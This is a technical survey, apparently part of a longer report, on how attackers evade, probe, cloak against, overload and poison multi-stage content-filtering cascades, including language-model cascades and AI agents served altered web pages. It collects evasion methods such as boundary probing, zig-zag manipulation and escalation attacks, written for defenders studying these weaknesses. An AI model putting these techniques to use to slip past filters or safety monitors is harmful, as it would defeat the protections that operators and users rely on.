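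Chrome's newer protection still has a local stage and a server stage. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes a language model, Gemini Nano, that runs on the user's computer in the browser's Enhanced Protection mode. Google says that certain page features trigger the model, which then extracts information such as the page's purpose. Chrome sends the results to the servers for a final verdict, so the local stage now gives the servers evidence as well as deciding which pages to escalate. But pages that don't trigger the model skip this layer, so an attacker could still learn something useful by inspecting the triggers.

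### What silent escalation hides

An operator can reveal less by escalating items silently, so that the submitter sees only the final result. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) analyses classifiers that can decline to decide about an item, where the attacker can see when they decline. A visible escalation gives the attacker the same kind of information.

The paper compares two policies for when a classifier abstains from deciding. Under the first, it abstains on items near its decision boundary, which separates the items it flags from those it doesn't. An attacker can infer from each abstention that the boundary is close, and the number of queries needed to locate the boundary with error ε grows as d log(1/ε), where d measures the complexity of the classifier family. Under the second, the classifier abstains at a fixed rate regardless of the item, and the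 number of queries grows as d/ε in the worst case. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% then takes about ten times as many queries, compared with about 1.5 times under the first policy. These figures leave out smaller logarithmic factors.

Early stages usually follow the boundary policy, escalating the items they are least sure about. This is the better policy against an attacker who already knows the classifier and only wants to push an item across the boundary. An operator who faces both this attacker and one still probing to learn the classifier would therefore probably do better to hide the escalations than to escalate different items.

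Attackers can sometimes infer the stages' decisions even when the system hides them. A block from an all-must-flag cascade means that every stage flagged the item, and a pass from an any-can-block cascade means that none did. The opposite results don't show which stage was responsible. Response times can also reveal that an item was escalated if the later stage is noticeably slower.

An attacker may not need to know which stage made the decision. The query bounds of Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only a classifier's final decisions, and they hold for a cascade of linear stages as well as for a single classifier. Silent escalation therefore hides information that could speed up probing, but it doesn't prevent attackers from searching for an item that gets through and is close to the one they want to send.

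### The cost of probing and the risk of detection

An attacker would want to use few queries because probes cost money and can attract attention, according to *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), which proposes a defence against much the same kind of attacker as Lowd and Meek's.

Whether the number of probes needed deters an attacker depends on how often the attacker can reuse the results. A spammer who sends 10,000 probes before a campaign of a million messages sends only 1% more messages in total. A fraudster who has to attempt a real payment for every probe, and can use each stolen card only a few times, would find it much harder to make 10,000 probes. Retraining can also make the results out of date, and Lowd and Meek leave open how useful they remain when the operator retrains the filter often.

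Operators can also try to detect the probes. Many probing methods send long series of similar items, so a defence can compare each new item with earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes such methods and another that looks for accounts that submit many items near the decision boundary. Nelson and colleagues note that attackers who start from their ideal item make their intentions easier to infer.

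These defences can raise false alarms because harmless users also submit similar items, such as successive stills from a security camera. An attacker whose items are already near the boundary may succeed before the operator reacts. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also reports that adaptive attackers can make their queries different enough to avoid detection by methods that compare individual items. Detecting probes makes an attack harder, but it can't be relied on to stop a careful attacker.

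### How spammers adapted to cheap checks

Email provides some evidence of how quickly real attackers adapt to early stages. Greylisting is a check that takes little computation. It refuses mail from unknown senders and asks them to try again later. Ordinary mail servers retry, but many spam programs move on to the next address. OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, an early report, describes 50% to 65% fewer mail sessions at sites including the University of Alberta.

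Spammers could get past greylisting by trying again. John Levine's blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, mentions the argument that this had made greylisting obsolete after almost a decade of use. In December 2011, Levine tested the idea with a week of logs from a mail server and published the results on CircleID. Of about 10,600 greylisted addresses, 35.8% never tried again and 31.5% tried again too soon.

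In the same logs, Levine found that few greylisted addresses later appeared on blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses known to send spam. Those that did usually appeared hours or days later, too late to help the operators who had hoped greylisting would delay spammers until blocklists caught up. A spammer who keeps moving to newly hijacked computers could therefore stay ahead of a blocklist without probing it, though these logs cover only one server.

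Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, ran 11 samples of the malware behind 93% of botnet spam in 2014 (spam sent by networks of hijacked computers). They tested greylisting and a rarer method, nolisting, in which a domain's primary mail server never answers, so senders have to try the secondary one. The results were the same for every sample within a family:

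| Malware | Share of botnet spam | Greylisting | Nolisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 46.9% | Stopped it | Failed |
| Kelihos | 36.3% | Failed | Stopped it |
| Darkmailer, two versions | 9.8% | Stopped it | Failed |

More than a decade after its introduction in 2003, greylisting alone stopped malware responsible for 57% of botnet spam. The two methods together stopped all of the malware tested. Pagani and colleagues conclude that spammers were adapting, but more slowly than many people had assumed.

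Some of the malware seemed designed around these checks. Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds before trying again, which is the default delay in popular greylisting software. Cutwail skipped the primary mail server and tried only the secondary one, even though only about 0.5% of domains used nolisting. Darkmailer got past nolisting just by trying the servers in the standard order, so its success isn't clear evidence of adaptation.

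None of these changes required probing, because public documents explain how both methods work. Kucherawy and Crocker report that implementers disagree about whether a greylisting server should give the reason for its refusal. Some think the explanation would tell spam programs when to try again, while others expect that only legitimate senders would read it. The standard makes no recommendation.

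Many spammers went years without retrying messages that greylisting had temporarily rejected, although the change was easy and they could have read about it. Kucherawy and Crocker explain that spammers care much more about volume than about any particular message, so moving on to the next address can be more worthwhile than trying again. An attacker who needs to get a specific item past a specific filter can't just move on to another target, so spammers' slow response to greylisting may be a poor guide to how quickly such an attacker would adapt.

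## Items that change between one stage and the next

The order of the stages can change the verdict on an item if the item changes between tests. The text of an email is fixed once a mail server has received it, so every filter examines the same words. But a link in the email leads to a web page, and the page's owner can edit it at any time or send different versions to different visitors. A scanner may load a harmless page from an address where the recipient later finds a fake login form.

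People who face a series of tests can also change between tests. A job candidate can prepare for the personnel interview, pass it, and then put all their effort into the technical interview, without having to impress the first interviewer again.

### Passing tests one at a time

In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a subject can gain by changing between stages. The paper belongs to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects can alter their features, at a cost, to get a better decision.

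The subject in the model must pass every test. This matches a cascade in which any stage can block an item, but not one in which every stage must flag an item to block it. All the tests are linear, and the subject knows them and their order. The effort of changing features is the straight-line distance between the old and new values.

If the tests run simultaneously, the subject's shortest move is to the nearest point that passes all of them. If they run in sequence, the subject can move to a different point for each test, and the distances add up. The shortest sequential route is never longer than the single move, because the subject can always go straight to a point that passes every test and stay there.

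In an example from the paper, a subject can move a shorter total distance by passing two tests in turn than by passing both at once. The subject has two features, x and y, which both start at 0. Test 1 requires 4y − 3x ≥ 1, and test 2 requires x ≥ 1. The nearest point that passes both is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come in turn, the subject can raise y to 0.25 to pass test 1, then raise x to 1 to pass test 2, for a total distance of 1.25. The subject would now fail test 1, since 4y − 3x has fallen to −2, but the cascade doesn't run that test again.

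Cohen and colleagues call this a zig-zag strategy. Their formula gives a minimum effort of exactly 1.24, slightly less than the simple route above requires.

In this example, the subject saves movement only when test 1 comes first, because raising x makes test 1 harder to pass. If test 2 comes first, the same formula gives a total movement of √2, which is no better than passing both tests at once. A subject who can move at most 1.3 in total would therefore pass in one order and fail in the other.

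### When the saving grows and when it disappears

Cohen and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much movement a subject can save by passing tests in turn instead of all at once. They use two tests, one easier to pass when y is high and the other when y is low. Test 1 requires x/g + y ≥ 1 and test 2 requires x/g − y ≥ 1, where g is any positive number. Adding the two conditions shows that x must be at least g to pass both at once, so a subject who starts at (0, 0) has to move a distance of g. To pass them in turn, the subject can move y to 1 and then to −1, a total distance of 3 however large g is. Passing both tests at once therefore takes ten times as much movement as passing them in turn if g is 30, and a hundred times as much if g is 300.

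The points that pass both tests form a wedge that gets narrower and further away as g grows. In the earlier example, the wedge's angle is about 53 degrees. For two tests on two features, the saving disappears once this angle reaches 90 degrees. From then on, the shortest move that passes test 2 never lowers the score on test 1, so the subject ends at a point that passes both tests and could have moved straight there without going any further.

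A test is monotone if raising any feature never turns a pass into a fail. Cohen and colleagues prove that a subject who starts out failing every one of a series of monotone tests saves nothing by taking them in turn. Their example of a test that isn't monotone is a loan check. A higher income normally helps, but an applicant who reports $3 million a year and wants to borrow $100,000 may look like a fraudster.

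Two spam filters that both count suspicious words are aligned, because removing such a word can't make either filter more likely to block the message. Zig-zagging helps an attacker only if a change that helps an item pass one stage makes it less likely to pass another.

### Tightening every test

Cohen and colleagues propose a defence for operators who want to admit no unqualified subjects. Subjects count as qualified if their original features pass every test, and each subject has a manipulation budget, the total distance they can move. The defence makes every test stricter by shifting its boundary by this distance. A subject who originally failed a test can then never pass it, even by using the whole budget on that test.

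The paper proves that if no test is redundant, no other set of linear tests admits more qualified subjects without also admitting unqualified ones. This holds whether the tests run simultaneously or in sequence, though sequential testing can admit more qualified subjects.

In the earlier example, with a budget of 1.3, the tightened tests require 4y − 3x ≥ 7.5 and x ≥ 2.3. The first threshold rises by 6.5 because moving one unit can change 4y − 3x by up to 5. The unqualified subject at (0, 0), who could pass the original tests one after the other, can no longer reach x = 2.3. A qualified subject at (1.3, 2.6) would need to move 1.41 to pass both tightened tests at once, which is over budget. When the tests are applied in sequence, this subject can pass the first by raising y by 0.25 and the second by raising x by 1, for a total of 1.25. The unqualified subject used the same moves to pass the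 original tests, but now only qualified subjects start close enough to benefit from them.

The defence harms qualified subjects near the original boundaries. One at (1, 1) would have to move 2.86 to pass and is rejected. Qualified subjects with smaller budgets than others are also at a disadvantage, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The harm would probably be greater in a content filter, because people who send harmless messages seldom rewrite them to suit the filter. Tightening every stage would mostly add false positives.

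### How realistic the assumptions are

Few attackers know every test and its order, which an operator could also randomise. An attacker who knows only the next test can still sometimes benefit from zig-zagging, by moving to the nearest point that passes that test. In the example, this means moving a total distance of 1.32, less than the 1.41 needed to pass both tests at once. But if test 2 comes first, the same approach means moving 1.8, and over a long series of tests it can be arbitrarily worse than planning ahead.

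Passing the tests one at a time never takes more effort than passing them all at once, whatever form the tests take. But the 90-degree rule and the defence rely on linear boundaries, which most modern classifiers don't have. The model also has original tests that are perfect on unaltered subjects, while real content filters make mistakes even when nobody is trying to evade them.

The budget is probably the hardest part to apply. An operator who sets it too low admits unqualified subjects, and one who sets it too high rejects qualified ones for no benefit. Distance is also a poor measure of how hard it is to change a web page, because a server that holds two versions can switch between them with almost no effort, however different they are. Cohen and colleagues leave open how vulnerable real screening processes are.

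### Subjects who can improve

Cohen and colleagues assume that manipulation never makes anyone more qualified. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, drop this assumption and ask whether a series of tests can lead people to improve instead of cheating.

In one model, a person has a true skill, which the tester can't observe, and a visible score. Real improvement raises both, while gaming raises only the score but takes less effort per point. A person with a high score moves up a level, where the threshold is higher and the reward is larger. A person with a low score moves down a level, and anyone in between stays put.

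With a single test, everyone games because it is cheaper. With repeated tests, improvement partly lasts into the next round, but the person has to pay for gaming again. If c₊ is the cost of a unit of improvement, its effective long-term cost is

(1 − βγ)c₊

where β is the weight the person gives to the next round compared with this one, and γ is the share of skill that they retain between rounds. If both are 0.8, the effective cost is 36% of c₊. Nobody then improves if improvement costs more than about 2.8 times as much as gaming, whatever thresholds the tester chooses.

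Below that limit, the choice of thresholds matters. Huang and colleagues also model a "leg-up" effect, in which reaching a higher level increases skill, as when a teacher gives more attention to a student who did well in the last exam. They prove that a tester can lead people to any level through honest effort alone if this effect is present, the rewards are large enough and gaming isn't too easy. Without the leg-up effect, there is a ceiling on the level people can reach, because skill fades faster than they are willing to replace it. In one of their credit-score simulations, improvement took 3.75 times as much effort as gaming, and the simulated borrower only gamed and got stuck at level five of eight.

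All the levels test the same score against rising thresholds, so there are no different criteria to zig-zag between. The model is also of limited use for content filters, because a phishing page that became harmless would no longer serve its purpose. It might be better suited to account checks, such as those in a marketplace that gives sellers more privileges as their record grows.

### How often pages differ for checkers

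Cloaking is the clearest real case of content that changes between checks. A website that uses it sends automated checkers something different from what its intended visitors receive. A phishing page has to look harmless to the scanner and deceive the visitor. A perfect scanner would catch any single version that deceived visitors, but it would miss the deception if the site sent it a separate, harmless version.

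*CrawlPhish*, a study by Zhang and colleagues of 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, found cloaking in 31.3% of them. The share rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. The study counted only cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser, so it left out cloaking in which the server decides which version to send.

Phishing kits are ready-made software packages that criminals use to build phishing sites. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits collected from 2020 to 2023. About 46% blocked visitors from listed internet addresses, such as those of security companies and search engines, and 21.8% had no evasion mechanism. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an earlier study that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. That is higher than the roughly 78% of kits with an evasion mechanism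 in the 2026 study, probably because the samples and definitions differed. Much of this code is copied, and nearly 10% of the kits in the 2026 study shared practically the same blocklist.

Cloaking seems to be especially common in attacks that succeed. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every email filter at five companies and then been reported by employees. From January to October 2024, experts confirmed 5,181 of these as malicious. Of 1,267 messages that led to a password-stealing page, 943 (74%) had that page behind a commercial bot check, which can stop a scanner from reaching it.

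This share would probably be lower among all phishing emails, since the filters had already removed those that were easier to detect. The sample also leaves out attacks that employees didn't notice. On the other hand, 16% of the malicious messages led only to error pages, and Boulila and colleagues suspect that some of those sites were live but had blocked their crawler.

Ordinary websites also treat automated visitors differently. The most recent measurement, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026), covers AI agents that read pages for users. In October 2026, the researchers requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under names including ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses. They compared each response with what an otherwise identical Chrome browser received within a minute or two.

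Pages change constantly because of advertisements and new headlines. When Chen and colleagues simply compared two Chrome visits, 7.2% of sites appeared to have sent different content. They therefore loaded each page in Chrome several times and counted only differences larger than this normal variation, which reduced the false alarms to 0.9%. In a test with changes that they had planted themselves, the method found 97%. The results for 4,705 distinct sites were:

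| Name given in the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (extra visit, as a control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Refusals were far more common than altered content. Most of the alterations also affected the unknown bot, and only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points were specific to AI names. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that served text addressed to AI systems without also serving it to browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a bank's sponsored copy.

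Many sites apparently refused the researchers' imitation of Anthropic's fetcher because it hadn't proved its identity. The real fetcher, which connects from published addresses, received 77% of the pages that the imitation had been refused. The study covers one week and compares only text, so it would miss a changed image. It also can't show how malicious sites behave, since it sampled popular ones.

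### Giving every stage the same version

An operator can prevent zig-zagging by saving a copy of the item when it arrives, using that copy at every stage it reaches, and delivering the same copy to the recipient. This makes the evaluation joint, so the subject in the example would again have to make a total change of 1.41. The operator can still run the stages in the order that takes the least work, without running every test on every item.

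Snapshots work well for messages and uploaded files but less well for web pages, because a cloaked site shows the scanner a harmless version. If the visitor then loads the live page, every stage will have classified the same copy, but not the page the visitor sees. Delivering the saved copy instead would solve this for an article but not for a shop or a bank, whose pages have to respond to the user.

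Another option is to repeat the early tests at the end. If test 1 uses 1 unit of computation and test 2 uses 10, repeating test 1 on everything that passes both adds at most 9% to the total. The subject in the example must then finish at a point that passes both tests, so the saving disappears. Repeating the tests protects against changes between stages, but not against changes after the last check or against a site that recognises the scanner every time.

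Checking a page when the user opens it deals with both problems. Google says it runs a model in the browser partly because the model can examine the page that the user actually receives. Google also reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a verdict from even an hour earlier may be useless. Central scanners can't examine every page people open, but *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) points out that each browser needs to check only the few pages its user is about to visit. However, attackers can inspect these local checks.

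Central scanners can instead try to look more like the intended victims. Nakano and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to choose a browser profile and location for each suspicious address, based on similar past cases. In a 21-day test on 32,487 addresses, it improved phishing detection by up to 33.8% over a standard scanner. It took an average of 16.7 seconds per address, so it suits a late stage better than an early one. A cascade that used it late would still miss any cloaked page that an early stage had cleared after an ordinary visit.

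The difference between versions can also serve as evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services load a page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that treats refusals and suspicious redirects as clues. In one case, the system combined a refusal with the server's address and a range of dates, and found 65 new addresses from the same campaign. A refusal alone would be a weak clue, because about a fifth of popular sites refuse visitors that identify themselves as AI agents.

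Computer security researchers call the underlying weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It also affects AI agents that act on what they read. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after an agent has chosen what to click but before the click takes effect. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks in which a file or other resource could change after the agent had checked it. They rewrote prompts, monitored the resource for changes, and merged the check and the action into one step. Together, these defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable gap from 12% to 8%.

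## How an early stage shapes the work and data of later ones

Attackers can also exploit the items that an early stage sends on. The early stage determines what the items reaching later stages look like, what share of them is harmful, and how many there are. It often also determines which items the operator can use as training data. These effects need different defences, because spare capacity doesn't prevent a later stage from misclassifying an unfamiliar mix of items, and accuracy doesn't help with items that the stage lacks the capacity to process.

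### The mix of escalated items

Bayes' theorem gives the share of escalated items that are harmful. Let b be the base rate, r the recall of stage one and f its false positive rate. Escalated harmful items make up a share br of all traffic, and escalated harmless items make up (1 − b)f. The harmful share after escalation is therefore

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

In the cascade with a million items, b is 0.001, r is 0.8 and f is 49,200/999,000, or about 0.049. The formula gives 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.0492) = 0.016, which matches the 1.6% from the earlier count.

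An attacker can change this mix through any of the three quantities. Sending more harmful items raises b, disguising them from stage one lowers r, and sending harmless items that stage one flags raises f.

A later stage tuned to the old mix can then make poor decisions. Suppose stage two blocks any item it estimates is more than 50% likely to be harmful. An item has features that are 20 times as common among escalated harmful items as among escalated harmless ones. If 1.6% of escalated items are harmful, this item has a 25% chance of being harmful, so stage two clears it. If a new campaign raises the harmful share to 10%, the same item has a 69% chance of being harmful, but stage two will still calculate 25% and clear it until the operator updates the model.

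In this example, stage two's recall and false positive rate haven't changed, but its threshold is now too lenient. An operator who knows the new share can correct it. Adjusting is harder when the escalated items look different. For example, if stage one starts blocking the obvious cases, only the difficult ones reach stage two, and its recall may fall below 0.95.

### Changes that move an item to another stage

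Even if every stage is robust against small changes to an item, the cascade may not be, because a small change can alter which stage makes the decision. Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) for classifiers that can certify their answers. A certificate guarantees that the classifier would give the same answer for every item within a fixed distance of the one it received. The cascade returns the first certified answer, or the last stage's answer if no stage certifies its answer.

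Suppose each item has a single score, and a certificate covers changes of up to 1 point. Classifier A labels an item harmful if its score is above 4, and classifier B does so if its score is at least 7. A runs first:

| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Harmful, certified | Doesn't run | Harmful, certified |
| 4.8 | Harmful, not certified | Harmless, certified | Harmless, certified |

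At 5.2, A can certify its answer because all scores from 4.2 to 6.2 are above 4. At 4.8 it can't, because a change of 1 point could lower the score to 3.8, which is below 4. The item therefore goes to B, which certifies it as harmless because all scores from 3.8 to 5.8 are below 7. An attacker who lowers the score by 0.4 therefore changes the cascade's answer from harmful to harmless. A's certificate was correct, since A still labels the item harmful at 4.8, but the cascade now uses B's answer.

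Mangal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that other researchers had trained. The largest gap was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where one cascade gave correct answers marked as certified for 96% of the test images but stayed correct under attack for only 11%. The gaps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were between 0.6 and 6.7 percentage points.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that cascading often makes classifiers less robust. Their results support this for MNIST, where seven of the eight cascades had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single classifier. All seven CIFAR-10 cascades had higher accuracy under attack than their best single classifier's certified accuracy, although a stronger attack might reverse this.

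Mangal and colleagues also prove that a form of weighted voting keeps the guarantee. It certifies the winning label only if that label's certified votes outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. In the example, A and B would cast equal certified votes for opposite labels at 5.2, so the vote would certify nothing. Voting generally requires running every classifier, so it loses most of the efficiency that makes a cascade attractive.

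Few content filters issue certificates, but the same weakness could affect any cascade that uses confidence to decide which stage settles an item.

### When a later stage runs out of capacity

Suppose the million items arrive in one day, and stage two normally receives 50,000 of them and can examine 60,000. If an attacker adds 20,000 junk items that stage one flags, stage two receives 70,000 and 10,000 go unexamined. The attack increases total traffic by only 2%. Ordinary harmless traffic would have to grow by about 40% to have the same effect, because stage one flags only 4.9% of it.

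If stage two chooses at random which items to examine, the 10,000 unexamined ones will include about 114 of the 800 escalated harmful items. The consequences depend on the default action:

- If the operator clears unexamined items, the cascade's recall falls from 76% to 65%.
- If the operator blocks them, recall stays at about 77%, but the cascade blocks about 7,000 ordinary harmless items as well as some of the junk.
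- If the items wait, the backlog grows by 10,000 every day. Stage two normally has 10,000 items of spare capacity a day, so a five-day flood takes another five days to clear.

An attacker who wants to get harmful items through would prefer the first default, and one who wants to disrupt the service would prefer either of the others. In each case, the junk doesn't need to get past any stage to help the attacker.

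### Flooding people with alerts

Network security teams have known about this problem since at least March 2001, when the FBI warned about Stick. This program automated what *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) calls an alert flood attack, in which the attacker sends traffic that imitates intrusions so that the detection system raises many false alerts. According to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), the system may lose alerts or stop working, and the analyst may be unable to tell real attacks from false ones.

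Analysts often have little spare capacity even without an attack. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) cites surveys in which a typical company's detection system raised at least 10,000 alerts a day, more than half of them false. In one survey, 64% of security teams said false positives overwhelmed them.

In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) modelled an attacker who hides real attacks among feints to exhaust the analysts' attention. Their defence makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that analysts are more likely to finish the inspections they start. In simulations, it reduced the risk by up to 20%. The simulations also suggest that the most damaging floods may take more resources than they are worth to attackers. These results depend on a mathematical model of human attention, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with real analysts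 would be.

In another model, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, overload is a game in which the defender moves first (Bhattacharya, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2019, *Cyber Threat Screening Using a Queuing-Based Game-Theoretic Approach*). The defender chooses how many inspection nodes to run to detect as many malicious requests as possible. The attacker then tries to maximise the chance that legitimate requests drop out of the system. The paper derives formulas for both players' best strategies.

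The game uses the Erlang B formula, which telephone engineers developed to calculate how many calls fail because all lines are busy. If there are N inspectors and no waiting line, the share of requests lost is

(Aᴺ/N!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ/N!)

where A is the load, the average number of inspectors that would be busy if there were always enough of them. With ten inspectors, a load of 5 loses 1.8% of requests and a load of 10 loses 21.5%. Doubling the load therefore makes losses about twelve times as high. Losses start before the average load reaches capacity because requests arrive irregularly.

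### Forcing items through more stages

Attackers can also increase the workload without sending more items, by making each item harder to classify at an early stage. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on early-exit networks, which are image classifiers that can stop after any of several layers once they are confident. Small changes to the images reduced the benefit of the early exits by 90% to 100%. When the early layers ran on a local device and the rest on a remote server, the changes made delays 1.5 to 5 times as long.

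Standard attacks designed to cause wrong answers didn't have this effect, and often made the network stop even earlier. Testing a cascade against evasion may therefore reveal little about how it handles attempts to slow it down. Hong and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, gave only limited protection.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied attacks on both the accuracy and the running cost of language model cascades. In these cascades, a small model answers a query and a decision module judges whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, a larger model answers instead. The researchers altered queries to try to affect both the small model and the decision module. Their experiments covered nine datasets, 12 language models and 33 cascade configurations.

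At worst, accuracy fell by 84.6%, token cost (a measure of the computation used) rose by 148.9%, and running time rose by 108.9%. These losses came from different settings of the attack. On a task that involved classifying news headlines, the results for one two-stage cascade were:

| Queries | Accuracy | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78% | 13.4 |
| Altered to prevent escalation | 23% | 7.3 |
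| Altered to force escalation | 63% | 22.5 |

Preventing escalation reduced accuracy the most, but it also cut costs by almost half, so an operator who watched only the running cost could mistake the attack for an improvement. A setting between the two extremes lowered accuracy to about 44% and raised the cost by 19%.

The cascade was also less robust than its larger model alone. In one test, altered queries reduced a cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%, but the larger model's only from 76% to 63%. Sun and colleagues show that a cascade makes more errors than its final model whenever the early models do worse than the final model on the queries they settle. The early models don't always do worse on ordinary queries, since this cascade was slightly more accurate than the larger model before the attack.

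The study also found that altering queries to mislead only the small model gave the decision module more wrong answers to judge. This spread errors through the cascade even though the attack didn't target the decision module.

Sun and colleagues tried several defences, with limited success. Three filters that look for unusual text raised accuracy on the headline task from 23% to between 42% and 50%. One filter, at its strictest setting, stopped about 80% of the altered queries but also interfered with 46% of ordinary ones. The researchers recommend avoiding very simple decision modules and monitoring for unusual escalation patterns.

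These cascades answer questions instead of filtering content, so the figures don't directly predict how a safeguard would perform. Later experiments measure the escalation rates of AI safeguards separately.

### Protecting a later stage's capacity

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reviews defences against attacks that slow AI systems down. They point out that a fixed limit on work doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker can't get around it by disguising the items. However, the limit also affects legitimate users who exceed it.

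A limit protects a stage only if it applies before that stage does its work. Showing analysts only the 100 most serious alerts saves the analysts' time, but doesn't reduce the work of the system that produced the alerts. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for camera-based object tracking that reduced tracking time under attack from 140 to 13 milliseconds by limiting the number of objects entering one step. In a different tracker, a slow step came before the limit and still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds. An operator with several stages therefore needs to measure their combined workload as well as limit each one.

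Limiting escalations per account prevents one account from filling the queue. With a limit of 100, an attacker would need 200 accounts to add 20,000 junk items. This helps if accounts are expensive or difficult to create, but not if the attacker can create thousands for free.

Priority queues can protect the most important items, for example by having stage two examine the items with the highest stage-one scores first. But this can do worse than random selection if the attacker's junk also gets high scores. Suppose all 20,000 junk items rank above everything else, and the scores don't otherwise separate harmful items from harmless ones. Stage two then examines only 40,000 of the original 50,000 items, and recall falls to 61%, compared with 65% under random selection. An operator could reserve some capacity for randomly selected items so that junk can't fill the whole queue.

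Another option is to prioritize trusted senders. *GateDrain* (2026) combines this with per-sender limits, for systems in which a small local model sends difficult items to a larger cloud model. If the system refuses an escalation, it uses the answer the local model has already computed. This avoids delay and further computation, but it keeps the errors that escalation was meant to correct.

According to Gu and colleagues, these measures protected authenticated users from a flood sent through many fake accounts, but didn't limit the total work from unauthenticated users. Adding a combined limit on all unauthenticated escalations reduced the delay exceeded by the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the system then refused 52.1% of legitimate unauthenticated escalations, up from 2.8%, so many legitimate users received a less accurate answer.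 Estimated accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

### When later verdicts become training data

A later stage can also influence the early one. The later stage's verdicts are usually more accurate, so an operator can train the early stage on them and do less hand labelling.

*Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a cascade that does this continuously. It starts by sending every item to a large language model and uses the outputs to train two smaller models. As the smaller models improve, they handle more items without the large model. In tests on four tasks, including detecting hate speech in forum posts, the cascade was about as accurate as the large model and reduced running costs by up to 90%. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a related system that stores a strong model's strategies and reasoning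 for a weaker model to use later.

This kind of training repeats the last stage's mistakes. In the cascade with a million items, stage two labels 40 harmful items as harmless. Training stage one on these labels could teach it to clear similar items, which would then no longer reach stage two.

Stage two provides no labels for the 200 harmful items that stage one cleared. If the operator assumes that all cleared items are harmless, 240 of the 1,000 harmful items enter the training data with the wrong label. The missing labels also bias estimates of the cascade's performance. Nie and colleagues' system partly avoids the problem by randomly sending some items straight to the large model, but it does so less often over time.

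### Contaminated training data

An attacker can exploit retraining even if every label is correct. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed this with SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam. The simulated attacker sent spam containing many words common in legitimate email. The filter's operator correctly labelled these messages as spam, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

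When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. But they were very long, so their share of the words was much larger. In a targeted version, the attacker tried to block one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid. An attacker who could guess 30% of that message's words changed the filter's decision 60% of the time.

In a cascade, an accurate last stage wouldn't prevent this attack. It would correctly label the attacker's messages as harmful and block them, and the early stage would then train on them with that label. If the retrained early stage flagged more ordinary email, the last stage would also have more messages to check.

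One of two defences that Nelson and colleagues tested checks each message before using it for training, by comparing small filters trained with and without it. If adding the message causes too many errors on other email, the operator leaves it out. In a small experiment, the check identified every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the targeted attack, because the harm appeared only when the targeted message arrived.

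The second defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after each round of training. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate email as spam during the broad attack, but almost all spam then ended up in the "unsure" category. If a cascade escalated everything in that category, the later stages would have to process almost all the spam as well, which would strain their capacity.

Later research has also examined training data that makes a model use more computation. Gu and colleagues report that pruning, which removes less useful parts of a model, cut the contaminated model's energy use from about four times normal to about 1.3 times, but also made the model less accurate.

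An operator can also test the retrained stage itself against the previous version on a fixed set of trusted examples before deploying it. This should catch broad damage like the 36% error rate in the SpamBayes experiment. A targeted attack could still go unnoticed if the trusted set contains nothing similar to the message the attacker wants to block.

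## Whether the cheapest order stays best against an adversary who adapts

The c/(1 − p) rule gives the order of tests that takes the least work on average for a given stream of traffic. That order stays best only if each test keeps settling the same share of items, every miss does the same damage, and attackers ignore the order. None of these conditions is safe to assume when attackers adapt.

### When attackers change the settling rates

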